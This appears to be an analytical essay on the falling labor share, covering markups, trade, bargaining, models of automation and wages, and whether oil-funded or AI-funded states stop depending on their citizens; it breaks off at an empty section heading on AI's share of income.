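Firms with more market power charge higher prices and hire fewer people, so a smaller share of their revenue goes to workers. If the second bracket in the formula is 0.7, the elasticity is 1 and firms have no power over wages, the labor share is 64 percent (0.7 ÷ 1.1) when prices are 10 percent above marginal cost and 58 percent (0.7 ÷ 1.2) when they are 20 percent above it.

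Estimates of the rise in markups differ widely. De Loecker and colleagues (2020) found that US markups rose from about 20 to 60 percent over forty years. Barkai (2020) found a rise of about 17 points, and earlier work by Karabarbounis and Neiman found about 6 points worldwide. In the example, a rise from 20 to 60 percent would cut the labor share from 58 to 44 percent. That is far more than the fall in any of the six US measures, so something else would have had to offset much of the effect. Karabarbounis accepts that markups rose but thinks the largest estimate makes no economic sense. He and Neiman attributed roughly half of the worldwide decline in the labor share to markups and the other half to cheaper capital goods.

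Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) emphasize the role of "superstar" firms. Large firms pay a smaller share of their income to workers than small firms do, and they have taken over a growing part of the economy. The total labor share can therefore fall even if it stays the same inside every firm. This can happen without competition weakening. In the two-firm example, the firm with better machines takes over the market under perfect competition.

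#### Globalization

Trade could lower the labor share in rich countries by moving factory work abroad, and GDN Online lists this among the main causes of the US decline, along with weaker unions. But the share also fell in China, India, Mexico and Thailand, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. In that version, countries with plentiful labor specialize in work that needs a lot of it, so their labor shares should rise.

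The labor share also fell in American industries that face little foreign competition. Comparing the two halves of the period from 1987 to 2021, Karabarbounis finds that it fell by about 12 percentage points in manufacturing, 9 in construction, 7 in retail and 5 in health care. It fell in 16 of 20 industries, and practically all of the national decline came from changes within industries rather than from activity moving between them. Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin (2013) had found broadly the same. Trade may still matter indirectly, for instance by making imported machinery cheaper everywhere, and Karabarbounis leaves the question open.

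#### Weaker bargaining

When workers lose bargaining power, firms can pay them less relative to what they produce. Some historical episodes fit this explanation. The US labor share rose on some measures during the New Deal, which strengthened workers' bargaining position, and the German share fell faster after the Hartz labor reforms of the 2000s weakened German workers' position.

Cross-country evidence that workers' loss of bargaining power lowered the labor share is less convincing. In the average rich country, the share of employees with the right to bargain has dropped by about 7 percentage points since the early 2000s, but the labor share has also fallen in Scandinavia, Austria and Belgium, where that right remained common. The labor share declined both in countries where minimum wages fell relative to other wages (Australia, France and the United States) and in countries where they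 rose (Canada, South Korea and Spain). Several recent studies of individual workplaces conclude that employers' power over wages has been decreasing.

Weaker bargaining power therefore plausibly contributed to the decline in particular countries, but it is a weak explanation of the decline across countries. It is also the explanation most directly related to human influence, because it would mean that workers lost some of their ability to make demands. If technology or markups caused the decline, workers may have kept that ability and still received a smaller share of a growing total income.

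### How much AI has contributed so far

AI cannot explain most of the decline, because the share had already dropped from 66 percent to the mid-50s by the 2010s. The international data mentioned above stop in 2019. It is harder to say whether AI has contributed to the latest record lows.

AI could lower the labor share most simply by raising output per hour while pay lagged behind. US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. Hiring Lab reads the recent growth as a recovery from the slump that followed the 2022 hiring surge, which would mean that the upswing did not start with AI. Phillips quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that returns on corporate capital shifted to a higher level around the pandemic. That timing also suggests that something other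 than AI started the recent gains for capital.

Prices played a large part in the 2026 decline. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly compensation rose by 4.5 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent. The labor share fell despite the pay increase because the prices of what nonfarm businesses produced rose by 4.1 percent. Pay still bought about 1 percent more consumer goods than a year earlier, because consumer prices rose more slowly than business output prices.

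In the second quarter, the clearest case, productivity grew at an ordinary annual rate of 2.1 percent and unit labor costs at 1.9 percent, but output prices rose at 7.0 percent. In the September data, nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output grew at an annual rate of 43 percent. This looks more like a rise in profit margins than widespread automation. Hours worked also rose, by 0.2 percent over the year to the third quarter.

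AI could still be having an effect that these totals are too coarse to show. Phillips notes that some researchers think it is already squeezing pay. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed this in November in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. According to Reuters, he saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and even evidence of AI adding jobs. But he also saw signs that AI may be replacing labor in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers.

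Barr described two possible outcomes. AI could become a cheap commodity that small businesses everywhere use, with widely shared gains. Or a few companies could come to dominate, so that more income goes to the owners of capital that displaces labor and the labor share keeps falling. He did not predict which would happen, and said no one knows how widely the benefits will spread.

### What a fall of one or two points can show

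Axios calculates that returning to the 1980 labor share would raise annual compensation by $2 trillion, or $12,000 for each employed American. Each percentage point of the labor share is therefore worth roughly $300 billion a year, or $1,800 per worker.

A one-point fall in the labor share is weak evidence about AI. The measure closest to the Bureau's fell by 2.3 points per decade from 1996 to 2022, or about one point every four years, and recent AI systems did not contribute to that decline. A further fall of two points by the mid-2030s would roughly match that trend. The same fall within a year would be several times the usual revision and would need a new explanation, but that could be a jump in prices rather than AI.

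AI would be a better explanation if the fall were concentrated in industries that use it heavily, if output per hour rose quickly there while hours worked fell, and if the labor share also fell when measured net of depreciation. Even this evidence would show only that AI was reducing pay relative to output. A drop from 53 to 51 percent could occur early on in any of the five imagined economies.

A fall in the labor share of ten points or more would be too large for measurement choices to explain. How economists treat the self-employed, housing, government and corporations changes the estimated postwar decline by at most about five points. A ten-point fall would take the labor share down to around 43 percent, and at that level who owns capital would matter more for most people's incomes than anything economists still dispute about the past decline.

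## What automation does to the labor share and to wages

Pay can rise while the labor share falls, as the first section showed. Whether automation has that effect depends on how easily machines can replace people and how much the machines add to output.

### More capital with the same technology

Economists often describe output with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution stays the same however much capital there is:

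Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Y is output, K capital, L labor, α the weight of capital and σ the elasticity. In a competitive market, firms keep hiring until one more unit of labor adds only as much output as it costs. The wage w is therefore the derivative of output with respect to labor:

w = (1 − α) × (Y ÷ L)^(1/σ).

Multiplying by L and dividing by Y gives

labor share = (1 − α) ÷ [α × (K ÷ L)^ρ + 1 − α].

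As in Nordhaus's model, more capital per worker therefore shrinks the labor share if σ is above 1 (ρ is then positive) and raises it if σ is below 1. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), and the share stays at 1 − α.)

Suppose capital has a weight of 0.4, there is one unit of labor, and capital grows from 1 unit to 16.

| | Output | Wage | Capital owners' income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
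| Capital of 1, any elasticity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Capital of 16, elasticity 2 | 4.84 | 1.32 | 3.52 | 27% |
| Capital of 16, elasticity 1 | 3.03 | 1.82 | 1.21 | 60% |
| Capital of 16, elasticity 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 0.06 | 96% |

At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and the bracket in the first formula is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 = 2.2. Output is 2.2² = 4.84, the wage is 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32, and the labor share is 1.32 ÷ 4.84, or about 27 percent.

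The wage more than doubles at all three elasticities, even where the labor share falls by more than half. At an elasticity of 0.5, capital owners have sixteen times as much capital but receive about a sixth of their former income. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), compare them to owners of desert oases who dig new ones until the desert is a swamp. The oasis owners have far more water to sell, but they earn less because the price has fallen by a larger factor.

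Adding capital can't lower the wage in this formula, because each worker has more to work with, but new technology can lower it by changing the formula itself. For example, with one unit each of capital and labor, raising the weight of capital from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves output at 1 but lowers the wage from 0.6 to 0.4.

### When machines take over tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) summarizes two opposing effects of automation on workers in this model. Machines displace people from some tasks, but they also make production cheaper, so firms expand and need more people for the remaining tasks.

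In the simplest version, every task receives an equal part of spending, so the labor share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. The wage is the labor share times output per worker, so if the labor share drops from 60 to 50 percent, output per worker has to rise by more than 20 percent for wages to rise. A 30 percent increase in output per worker would raise wages by about 8 percent, while a 5 percent increase would leave them about 12 percent lower.

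Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" if it displaces many workers but barely raises productivity. An example would be a self-checkout machine that costs almost as much to run as a cashier. The shop buys it to save a few cents on each customer, but the cashier loses a whole wage. A machine that did the job for almost nothing would displace the same cashier but leave customers with much more money to spend on other people's work. Mediocre AI could therefore be worse for wages than excellent AI, at least while people still have other tasks to move to.

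New tasks are the third part of the account. In the example, if output per worker rises by 10 percent and people are left with 50 percent of tasks, wages fall by about 8 percent. If new kinds of work bring people's fraction of tasks back up to 55 percent, wages rise by about 1 percent instead. But new tasks only help workers if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. Past machines were too specialized to take over most new jobs as they appeared, but a general AI system may not have that limitation.

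Yango finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI exceeds a threshold, which he places well above standard estimates. This is reassuring only if those estimates still apply. They come from technologies that could do a small part of what people do, and the worry is that AI could do nearly all of it.

An average wage can also hide large losses. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, simulates an economy in which households differ in skill and wealth and cannot insure themselves against losing their skills. In his adverse scenario, firms choose a level of automation that, under the model's formulas, cuts paid low-skill work by about 80 percent and raises general productivity by about 9 percent. Household consumption ends up lower than it would without automation. In a second scenario,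 consumption ends up higher because productivity gains are stronger, old equipment keeps more of its value and more households own part of the gains. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios, though he describes the adverse one as a stress test and chose several of its most important numbers himself.

### Autor and Kausik's estimate

MIT labor economist David Autor and independent researcher B.N. Kausik go further in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) and argue that a falling labor share has raised wages. In their account, a lower share directly reduces the wage but can indirectly raise it if the technology that lowers the share also raises output.

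Their theorem assumes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. The highest possible wage and the labor share that produces it then depend only on the amount of capital per unit of labor. With some further conditions on how output responds to the labor share, a single share between 0 and 100 percent maximizes the wage.

When the elasticity is 1, for example, the wage is λ × k^(1 − λ), where λ is the labor share and k is capital per unit of labor. The wage is highest when λ = 1 ÷ ln k. With 16 units of capital per unit of labor, automation raises wages until the labor share falls to about 36 percent and lowers them after that. The wage is 1.82 at a share of 60 percent, 2.12 at 36 percent and 1.21 at 10 percent.

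Autor and Kausik tested which side of the peak real economies are on by fitting a production function to US data for 1954–2019 and to data for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They conclude that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4, say) raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of US wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

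A serious weakness of these estimates is that they depend on the unit used to measure capital. The real effect of automation can't depend on whether someone counts in dollars or in thousands of dollars. The unit matters here because the formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work. If the unit is chosen so that each hour of work comes with exactly one unit of capital, the logarithm is zero, and the formula implies that a 1 percent fall in the labor share lowers wages by 1 percent, whatever the elasticity. The 36 percent in the example has the same defect, since it depends on calling the capital stock 16. The problem arises because the calculation holds measured efficiency fixed while the labor share changes, and what this assumes about the output gained from automation depends on the unit.

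The theorem still holds, but the finding that all twelve countries are on the favorable side of the peak is weak evidence. Autor and Kausik themselves note that a falling labor share would lower wages directly if it came from market power, and rising markups may explain much of the US decline, as the previous section described. They also warn that average wages can rise while wages in some sectors fall, and that income becomes more unequal as more of it goes to the owners of capital.

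### Whether full automation takes the share to zero

In the example with an elasticity of 2, the labor share keeps falling toward zero as capital grows. Trammell and Patel expect something like this. They accept that capital has been a poor substitute for labor so far, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this for the United States, though Karabarbounis favors higher estimates. But they argue that once robots and computers can do everything people do, labor no longer limits production, so more machines keep adding value and the share of income going to their owners approaches 100 percent.

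Trammell and Patel's conclusion requires that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. They don't claim that wages would collapse, and in a later note they say absolute wages might even be very high.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a falling labor share is plausible, but that an elasticity above 1 is not enough to bring it to zero. People must also keep building capital, which they do only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting to consume. If the return falls below that level, capital stops growing and the labor share settles above zero.

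In the example, at an elasticity of 2, an extra unit of capital at first adds 0.40 units to yearly output. This return falls toward 0.16 as capital accumulates, but never goes below it. If savers need a return of 10 percent a year to cover depreciation and impatience, they never stop investing, and the labor share falls toward zero. If they need a 20 percent return, they stop at 36 units of capital, where the labor share is 20 percent. If they need a 33 percent return, they stop at about 2 units, where the labor share is about 52 percent.

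Albrecht considers a hurdle of 33 percent realistic for advanced AI hardware, which could lose 30 percent of its value each year. He argues that fast progress makes machines better substitutes for people but also makes them obsolete sooner. Obsolescence does raise the cost of owning a machine, but it probably doesn't stop the accumulation. A chip loses value because next year's chip does the same work for less. If the price of machine work falls by 30 percent a year, the same savings buy about 43 percent more of it each year. The hurdle is a percentage of the machine's price, so it falls in dollar terms as that price falls.

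A shortage of land or energy would be a better reason for capital to stop growing. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, so such a shortage may be far off. When it comes, much of the income could go to the owners of land and energy rather than to workers.

Albrecht also says that labor would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, shows why that doesn't follow. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes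 ever more valuable, but it can grow with a fixed amount of supplementary work. All bottleneck work is eventually automated in his model, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = B × (Q + c × L),

where Q is computing power, c is the amount of it needed to replace one worker, and B is the output from one unit of it. The wage is B × c, because that is what a firm would otherwise spend on computing. The labor share is c × L ÷ (Q + c × L). With 100 workers, each replaceable by one unit of computing power, the share is 50 percent when Q is 100, 10 percent when Q is 900 and 1 percent when Q is 9,900. The wage is the same each time.

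Restrepo's figures also suggest how far away this might be. He puts the computing capacity of the whole economy at about 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at 10^15 or more, so eight billion brains would have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. His upper estimate for computing in the long run is 10^54, which would make the human part negligible.

He also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI. A group of workers could in principle leave and run the old economy among themselves, earning what they used to earn. If markets are competitive and the economy is efficient, they must earn at least that much by staying. The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, because otherwise the breakaway group would have to compete with AI firms for land and energy. It also applies only to total wages, so some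 workers can lose. When AI learns the last task that only a certain group could do, that group loses its scarcity premium and its wage drops.

*Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), treats the benefit to workers as much less certain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computing, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Going from partial to full automation could make them worse off, and wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

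### Tasks that stay scarce

The bottleneck argument is the main reason to expect a high labor share despite extensive automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture, for example, became far more productive, so food became cheap and people spent more of their income on other things. Growth then depends on what is essential and hard to improve. If AI makes most tasks very cheap but a few essential ones still need people, spending shifts toward those few.

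This happens in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, where the labor share rises to 96 percent. If automation also raises the weight of capital from 0.4 to about 0.91, so that people do only a small part of the work, the labor share returns to exactly 60 percent, output is 7 and the wage is 4.2. IESE Insight reports the argument that machines could take over many human jobs without changing the labor share. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* makes a related argument about "weak links": a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive.

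The argument holds only if there is at least one essential task that machines can't take over. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell notes that the labor share also falls toward zero in the model of Aghion and colleagues if automation goes far enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such a task will remain.

The labor share could stay high if customers want some work, such as playing a concert, done by a person even when a machine could do it equally well. Trammell shows that a mild preference for human work can be enough. In his illustration, machine-made goods can give a consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction and human performances at most 1. With one unit of labor per person, the labor share is about 9 percent when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52 percent when there are five and 99 percent when there are ten. The share is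 so high at ten units because people have so many machine-made goods that more would be worth almost nothing to them.

Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will keep the share high. Beaches, historical artifacts and patented products are also scarce and could absorb the spending instead. Attending a human performance also takes time, which people may prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment. And inventors keep creating new products that can replace scarce ones. Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent because other companies developed alternatives, even though nobody else can sell the original. Trammell describes his arguments as "of varying rigor", and the one about new products seems the strongest, since people have found substitutes for most things that became expensive. Even if the share stays high, it could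 be only because a few star performers earn enormous sums, which would do little for everyone else.

### The labor share in the five cases

These results make a rise or a fall in the labor share hard to interpret. Under ordinary productivity growth, the labor share can fall from 60 to 27 percent while wages more than double, as in the first example.

Restrepo's economy with a labor share of 1 percent could have broad ownership if every household owned an equal part of the computing power that receives the other 99 percent of income and could direct how firms used it.

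The labor share can also stay high under paper ownership. Suppose AI systems decide which houses to build, which medicines to develop and which companies to fund, but people still do the nursing, the repairs and other work that is expensive to automate. Most income could go to workers because AI has made everything else cheap. A labor share of 96 percent would then reflect how scarce human work is, even though workers had no say in those decisions.

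Bottlenecks, like lag, make a stable labor share weaker evidence that humans still have influence. Suppose bottlenecks raise the probability of a stable share, given that humans have lost influence, from the earlier 0.1 to 0.3. Observing a stable share then lowers a 10 percent estimate of lost influence only to about 8 percent. Rising wages would not settle whether humans have kept their influence either, because wages can rise in all five cases.

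## Whether being needed as workers gives people influence

The labor share is evidence about human influence only if people's influence comes from being needed as workers. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Governments and firms respond to people because they depend on people's work and on the taxes it yields.
2. The labor share measures that dependence.
3. Votes, ownership and government transfers would not replace the influence people lose when nobody needs their work.

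History gives some support to the claim that being needed as workers gives people influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built public schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar point about firms. Silicon Valley companies offered stock options and free gourmet meals because programmers could leave for a competitor. But industrializing countries changed in many ways at once, which makes the effect of needing workers hard to isolate. A better test is a government that gets its money from something other than its people's work.

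### Governments that live from oil

A government that sells oil can fund itself without most of its citizens' work. If dependence on workers makes governments responsive, an oil-funded government should be less responsive than others. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the idea as "no taxation, no representation".

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil exports make countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He predicted each country's score on a 0–10 scale of democracy from its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's own score five years earlier. By his estimate, oil alone lowered the score by 1.5 points in countries such as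 Kuwait and Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people for the same revenue, did not lower the score.

The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross's estimates imply that a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if its income was $8,000. Large discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

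Ross also tested whether low taxes explained oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised 10 percentage points more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods scored about 0.2 points higher on democracy. Adding this variable shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, so low taxes may explain about a sixth of it. The result is hard to apply to AI because Ross counted corporate taxes together with personal ones. A state funded entirely by taxes on automated companies would have the same value on his tax measure as one funded entirely by taxes on its citizens' wages.

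Oil may also not be the cause of the difference, because countries with oil may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself as its oil exports change. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800, controlled for such fixed differences between countries, and concluded that there is no resource curse.

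Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the oil money until governments in developing countries nationalized the industry. Lall (2017) filled gaps in the data statistically and also found the effect only after nationalization.

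If oil lets governments ignore their citizens, governments should become more responsive as oil production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries with at least ten years of falling production. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers. This could be because the governments came to depend more on taxes. But a government with less oil money also has less to spend on police and political favors, which could produce the same result.

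Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports that researchers still disagree on whether the curse exists, though there is substantial evidence that oil stabilizes authoritarian rule. Ross's (2015) review of the research reaches the same conclusion about authoritarian governments. The evidence that oil undermines existing democracies is weaker. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* notes that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while industrializing partly on resource revenues. Guyana recently made an enormous oil discovery, but Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* does not find the political transformation there that the theory suggests.

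Norway is the usual counterexample. It gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who says that before Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy dating from 1905, a capable bureaucracy with little corruption, a working legal system, and media that scrutinized these institutions. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly high levels of democracy did not.

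Norway is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because about 70 percent of its state revenue still comes from sources other than oil and its economy still depends on people's work. It shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but not whether one could survive when the state needs hardly anyone's work.

Dependence also can't be the only thing that makes rulers treat people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources in 1995–2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, argue that rulers such as Oman's were generous because they faced credible threats of revolt. Omanis had some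 influence because they could endanger the government, even though it did not need their taxes.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on incentives as oil. In their account, powerful organizations look after people either because it is profitable or because people can affect who holds power. Once AI does the work, they expect states to get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, so educating citizens will no longer bring in money. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government will have little reason to fund schools. This weakens the hope that demand for human work will keep the labor share high, because somebody has to be able to pay for that work.

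They think this "intelligence curse" would be stronger than the oil version. Oil runs out, so oil states have a long-term reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people as soldiers, officials and oil workers, but AI and robots could eventually replace all of them. They also think competition makes the problem worse, because a country that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that does not.

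The analogy is weaker in other respects. If Andersen and Ross are right, the oil curse began when governments took the oil money from private companies. Income from AI goes to private companies first, and they can resist a government or threaten to move in a way that an oil field can't. The result might be powerful companies facing a weak government, which is closer to narrow ownership than to Saudi Arabia. Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, so they can prosper while their own citizens are poor. AI companies that sell to domestic businesses would lose revenue if those businesses' customers had no income. (Drago and Laine reply that much of the economy could eventually run in loops without human consumers.)

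The leading AI companies are also mostly in a rich, long-established democracy, the kind of country where the evidence for an oil curse is weakest. This is only partly reassuring, because those democracies have always needed workers. The oil research makes it quite plausible that AI revenue would help existing autocrats stay in power, but it is much weaker support for the prediction that democracies would abandon their citizens.

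### When people stop working

Even if governments and firms respond to people because they need them as workers, the labor share could be a poor measure of that need. It is an average, and workers' leverage depends on what happens when they stop working.

In a competitive economy, the labor share indicates how much output is lost in a small stoppage. If the share is 50 percent and everyone works 1 percent less, output falls by about 0.5 percent. The loss from a large stoppage also depends on how easily machines can replace people. The table shows three economies that all start with a labor share of 50 percent and have a fixed amount of capital.

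| How easily machines replace people | 10% of work stops | 50% of work stops | All work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | −5% of output | −25% | −50% |
| Elasticity of 1 | −5% | −29% | −100% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | −5% | −33% | −100% |

The labor share is the same in all three economies, but a general strike would halve output in one and stop it in the other two. Even the first row may exaggerate workers' leverage. In Restrepo's economy, computing power can do any job for the same cost as a worker, so an employer can replace a striker at no extra cost. Workers as a group could therefore receive half of all income even though no single employer would lose anything if its own workers left.

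Workers can also have a lot of leverage when their total pay is a tiny share of the economy. For example, 1,000 dockworkers who earn $100,000 each might operate a port that handles $200 billion of goods a year. Their pay totals $100 million a year, but a two-week strike would hold up almost $8 billion of goods. A million warehouse workers who earn $40,000 each are paid 400 times as much in total, but their strike might achieve nothing if their employers could replace them with robots within days at the same cost. If the port automated its cranes, the dockworkers would lose their leverage, but the labor share of a $30 trillion economy would fall by only about 0.0003 percentage points.

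The dockworkers' leverage also belongs only to them. They may use it to win higher pay for themselves while everyone else waits for goods. In a country with a few indispensable groups and a large replaceable majority, those groups would have a lot of influence as workers, but most people would have very little. A good measure would therefore have to show how widely people share the ability to stop production.

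### Unions, strikes and taxes as measures

Union density, the percentage of employees who belong to a union, is easy to collect, but it measures how organized workers are, not how much leverage they have. Warehouse workers could all join a union and still be easy to replace. Bargaining rights have the same weakness as an indicator.

Strike outcomes are a more direct measure of workers' leverage. But strikes are rare both where workers are too weak to try and where they are so strong that employers give in beforehand, so a low number of strikes could mean either. A more informative measure would be how much output each strike stops and how quickly the employer restores it without the strikers. If recovery times shrank across many industries, workers would be losing leverage even if pay and union membership stayed the same. This measure would test AI's effect, though it would miss threats that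 worked without a strike, and employers may be reluctant to reveal how much a strike hurt them. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that generative AI weakens workers' bargaining power by making once-scarce skills abundant, but this is a prediction from supply and demand rather than a finding about actual bargaining.

The share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages would measure governments' dependence on workers more directly. Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold if rich countries' budgets came to resemble those of resource states, with revenue coming from AI companies instead of oil. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia.

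Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent. With a labor share of income of 60 percent, wage taxes provide 69 percent of its revenue (18 ÷ 26). If the labor share falls to 30 percent, they provide 39 percent (9 ÷ 23). The wage-tax share of revenue falls with the labor share, as it should, and it reflects the government's dependence on workers, which is the relationship the argument is about.

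The wage-tax share can also change when the need for workers has not. If the same government abolished the tax on pay and taxed profits instead, the share would drop to zero even though people still did all the same work. Employers, and through them the government, would need workers as much as before. Sales taxes are also hard to interpret. When workers pay them out of their wages, the government depends on their work, but when people pay them out of government benefits, the government is getting back some of its own money. A statistician would have to trace where shoppers got their money before counting sales taxes as dependence on citizens.

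The wage-tax share and strike recovery times would work best together, since the first measures how much governments depend on workers and the second how much firms do. If both fell while tax rates stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that this dependence had declined than a fall in the labor share alone. It would still not be evidence that people had lost influence if they could get it some other way.

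### Influence without work

Retired people do no paid work and the state can't expect a return from investing in them, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on pensions and are often afraid to cut them. Many retirees also own homes and shares, which may give them influence too. Drago and Laine's account can explain the pension spending, because retirees vote and so affect who holds power. But if votes are enough for retirees, it isn't obvious why they would stop being enough when everyone else stops working.

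Retirees have influence without working, possibly because they live among workers. Workers pay for pensions, expect to receive them one day, and have parents who depend on pensions now. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger people whose work it needs. The example of retirees therefore does not show that a whole population can have influence without working.

Kulveit and colleagues raise another objection to redistribution as a solution. Taxing citizens makes a government depend on their productivity and cooperation. If it instead collects the income from AI and distributes it, citizens lose that economic leverage and come to depend on the government, which gains leverage over them. Someone who lives on a state benefit usually can't turn to another state after a dispute, whereas a worker can look for another employer.

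This reply is convincing about benefits that officials can withdraw at will, but less so about a democracy where everyone receives the same payment by law, because a government that cut it would offend nearly every voter at once. The payment is then only as safe as elections and courts, which need people to enforce their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments have needed human security forces, whose members can refuse orders. AI could remove that check and make revolts much easier to prevent. Drago and Laine similarly doubt that Oman's route would work again, because a government with advanced surveillance and autonomous drones would have little to fear from its people.

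Votes and transfers could therefore make up for the loss of economic dependence while governments still need people to carry out orders, but much less reliably afterwards. This makes the automation of armies, police forces and tax offices important to track, and the labor share is almost useless for that purpose. If those employees earned 2 percent of national income, replacing all of them would lower the economy-wide labor share by about two percentage points, no more than it ordinarily changes in a decade. The official US series excludes the government, so it would probably not show the change at all.

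## AI's share of income and households' share of output

Two other national-accounts ratios could show whether people are losing influence. AI's share of income would measure the fraction of total income paid for AI systems' work, counted separately from human labor and other capital. The household consumption share measures the fraction of output that households consume.

### Where AI appears in the accounts

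National accountants classify a purchase by who buys it and what for, so spending on AI falls into many categories. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) trace the main ones in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. A personal ChatGPT subscription is household consumption. A law firm's subscription is an input, which GDP includes only through the price of legal advice. Renting servers to train a model counts as investment if the company records it as research, and a foreign firm's use of servers in the United States is an export.

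Imported servers add to investment but also to imports, which GDP subtracts, so buying one leaves GDP unchanged. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that net imports of large computers reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Technology investment seemed to add more than one percentage point to annualized US growth in early 2025, but Carpinelli and colleagues find that it added only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports.

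The US GDP accounts do not isolate AI because their product tables have no category solely for it, according to *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), a paper by staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts. The tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade, but they mix AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. The Bureau could build a satellite account for AI, which would regroup existing activity around that theme, as it has done for the digital economy (10 percent of GDP in 2022). It would need private data or company reports to separate out the AI part, and new government surveys would take many years.

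Some spending on AI doesn't count as investment. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that when companies prepare data, test systems and redesign work around AI, they usually book the spending as running costs.

### A rough estimate of AI's share

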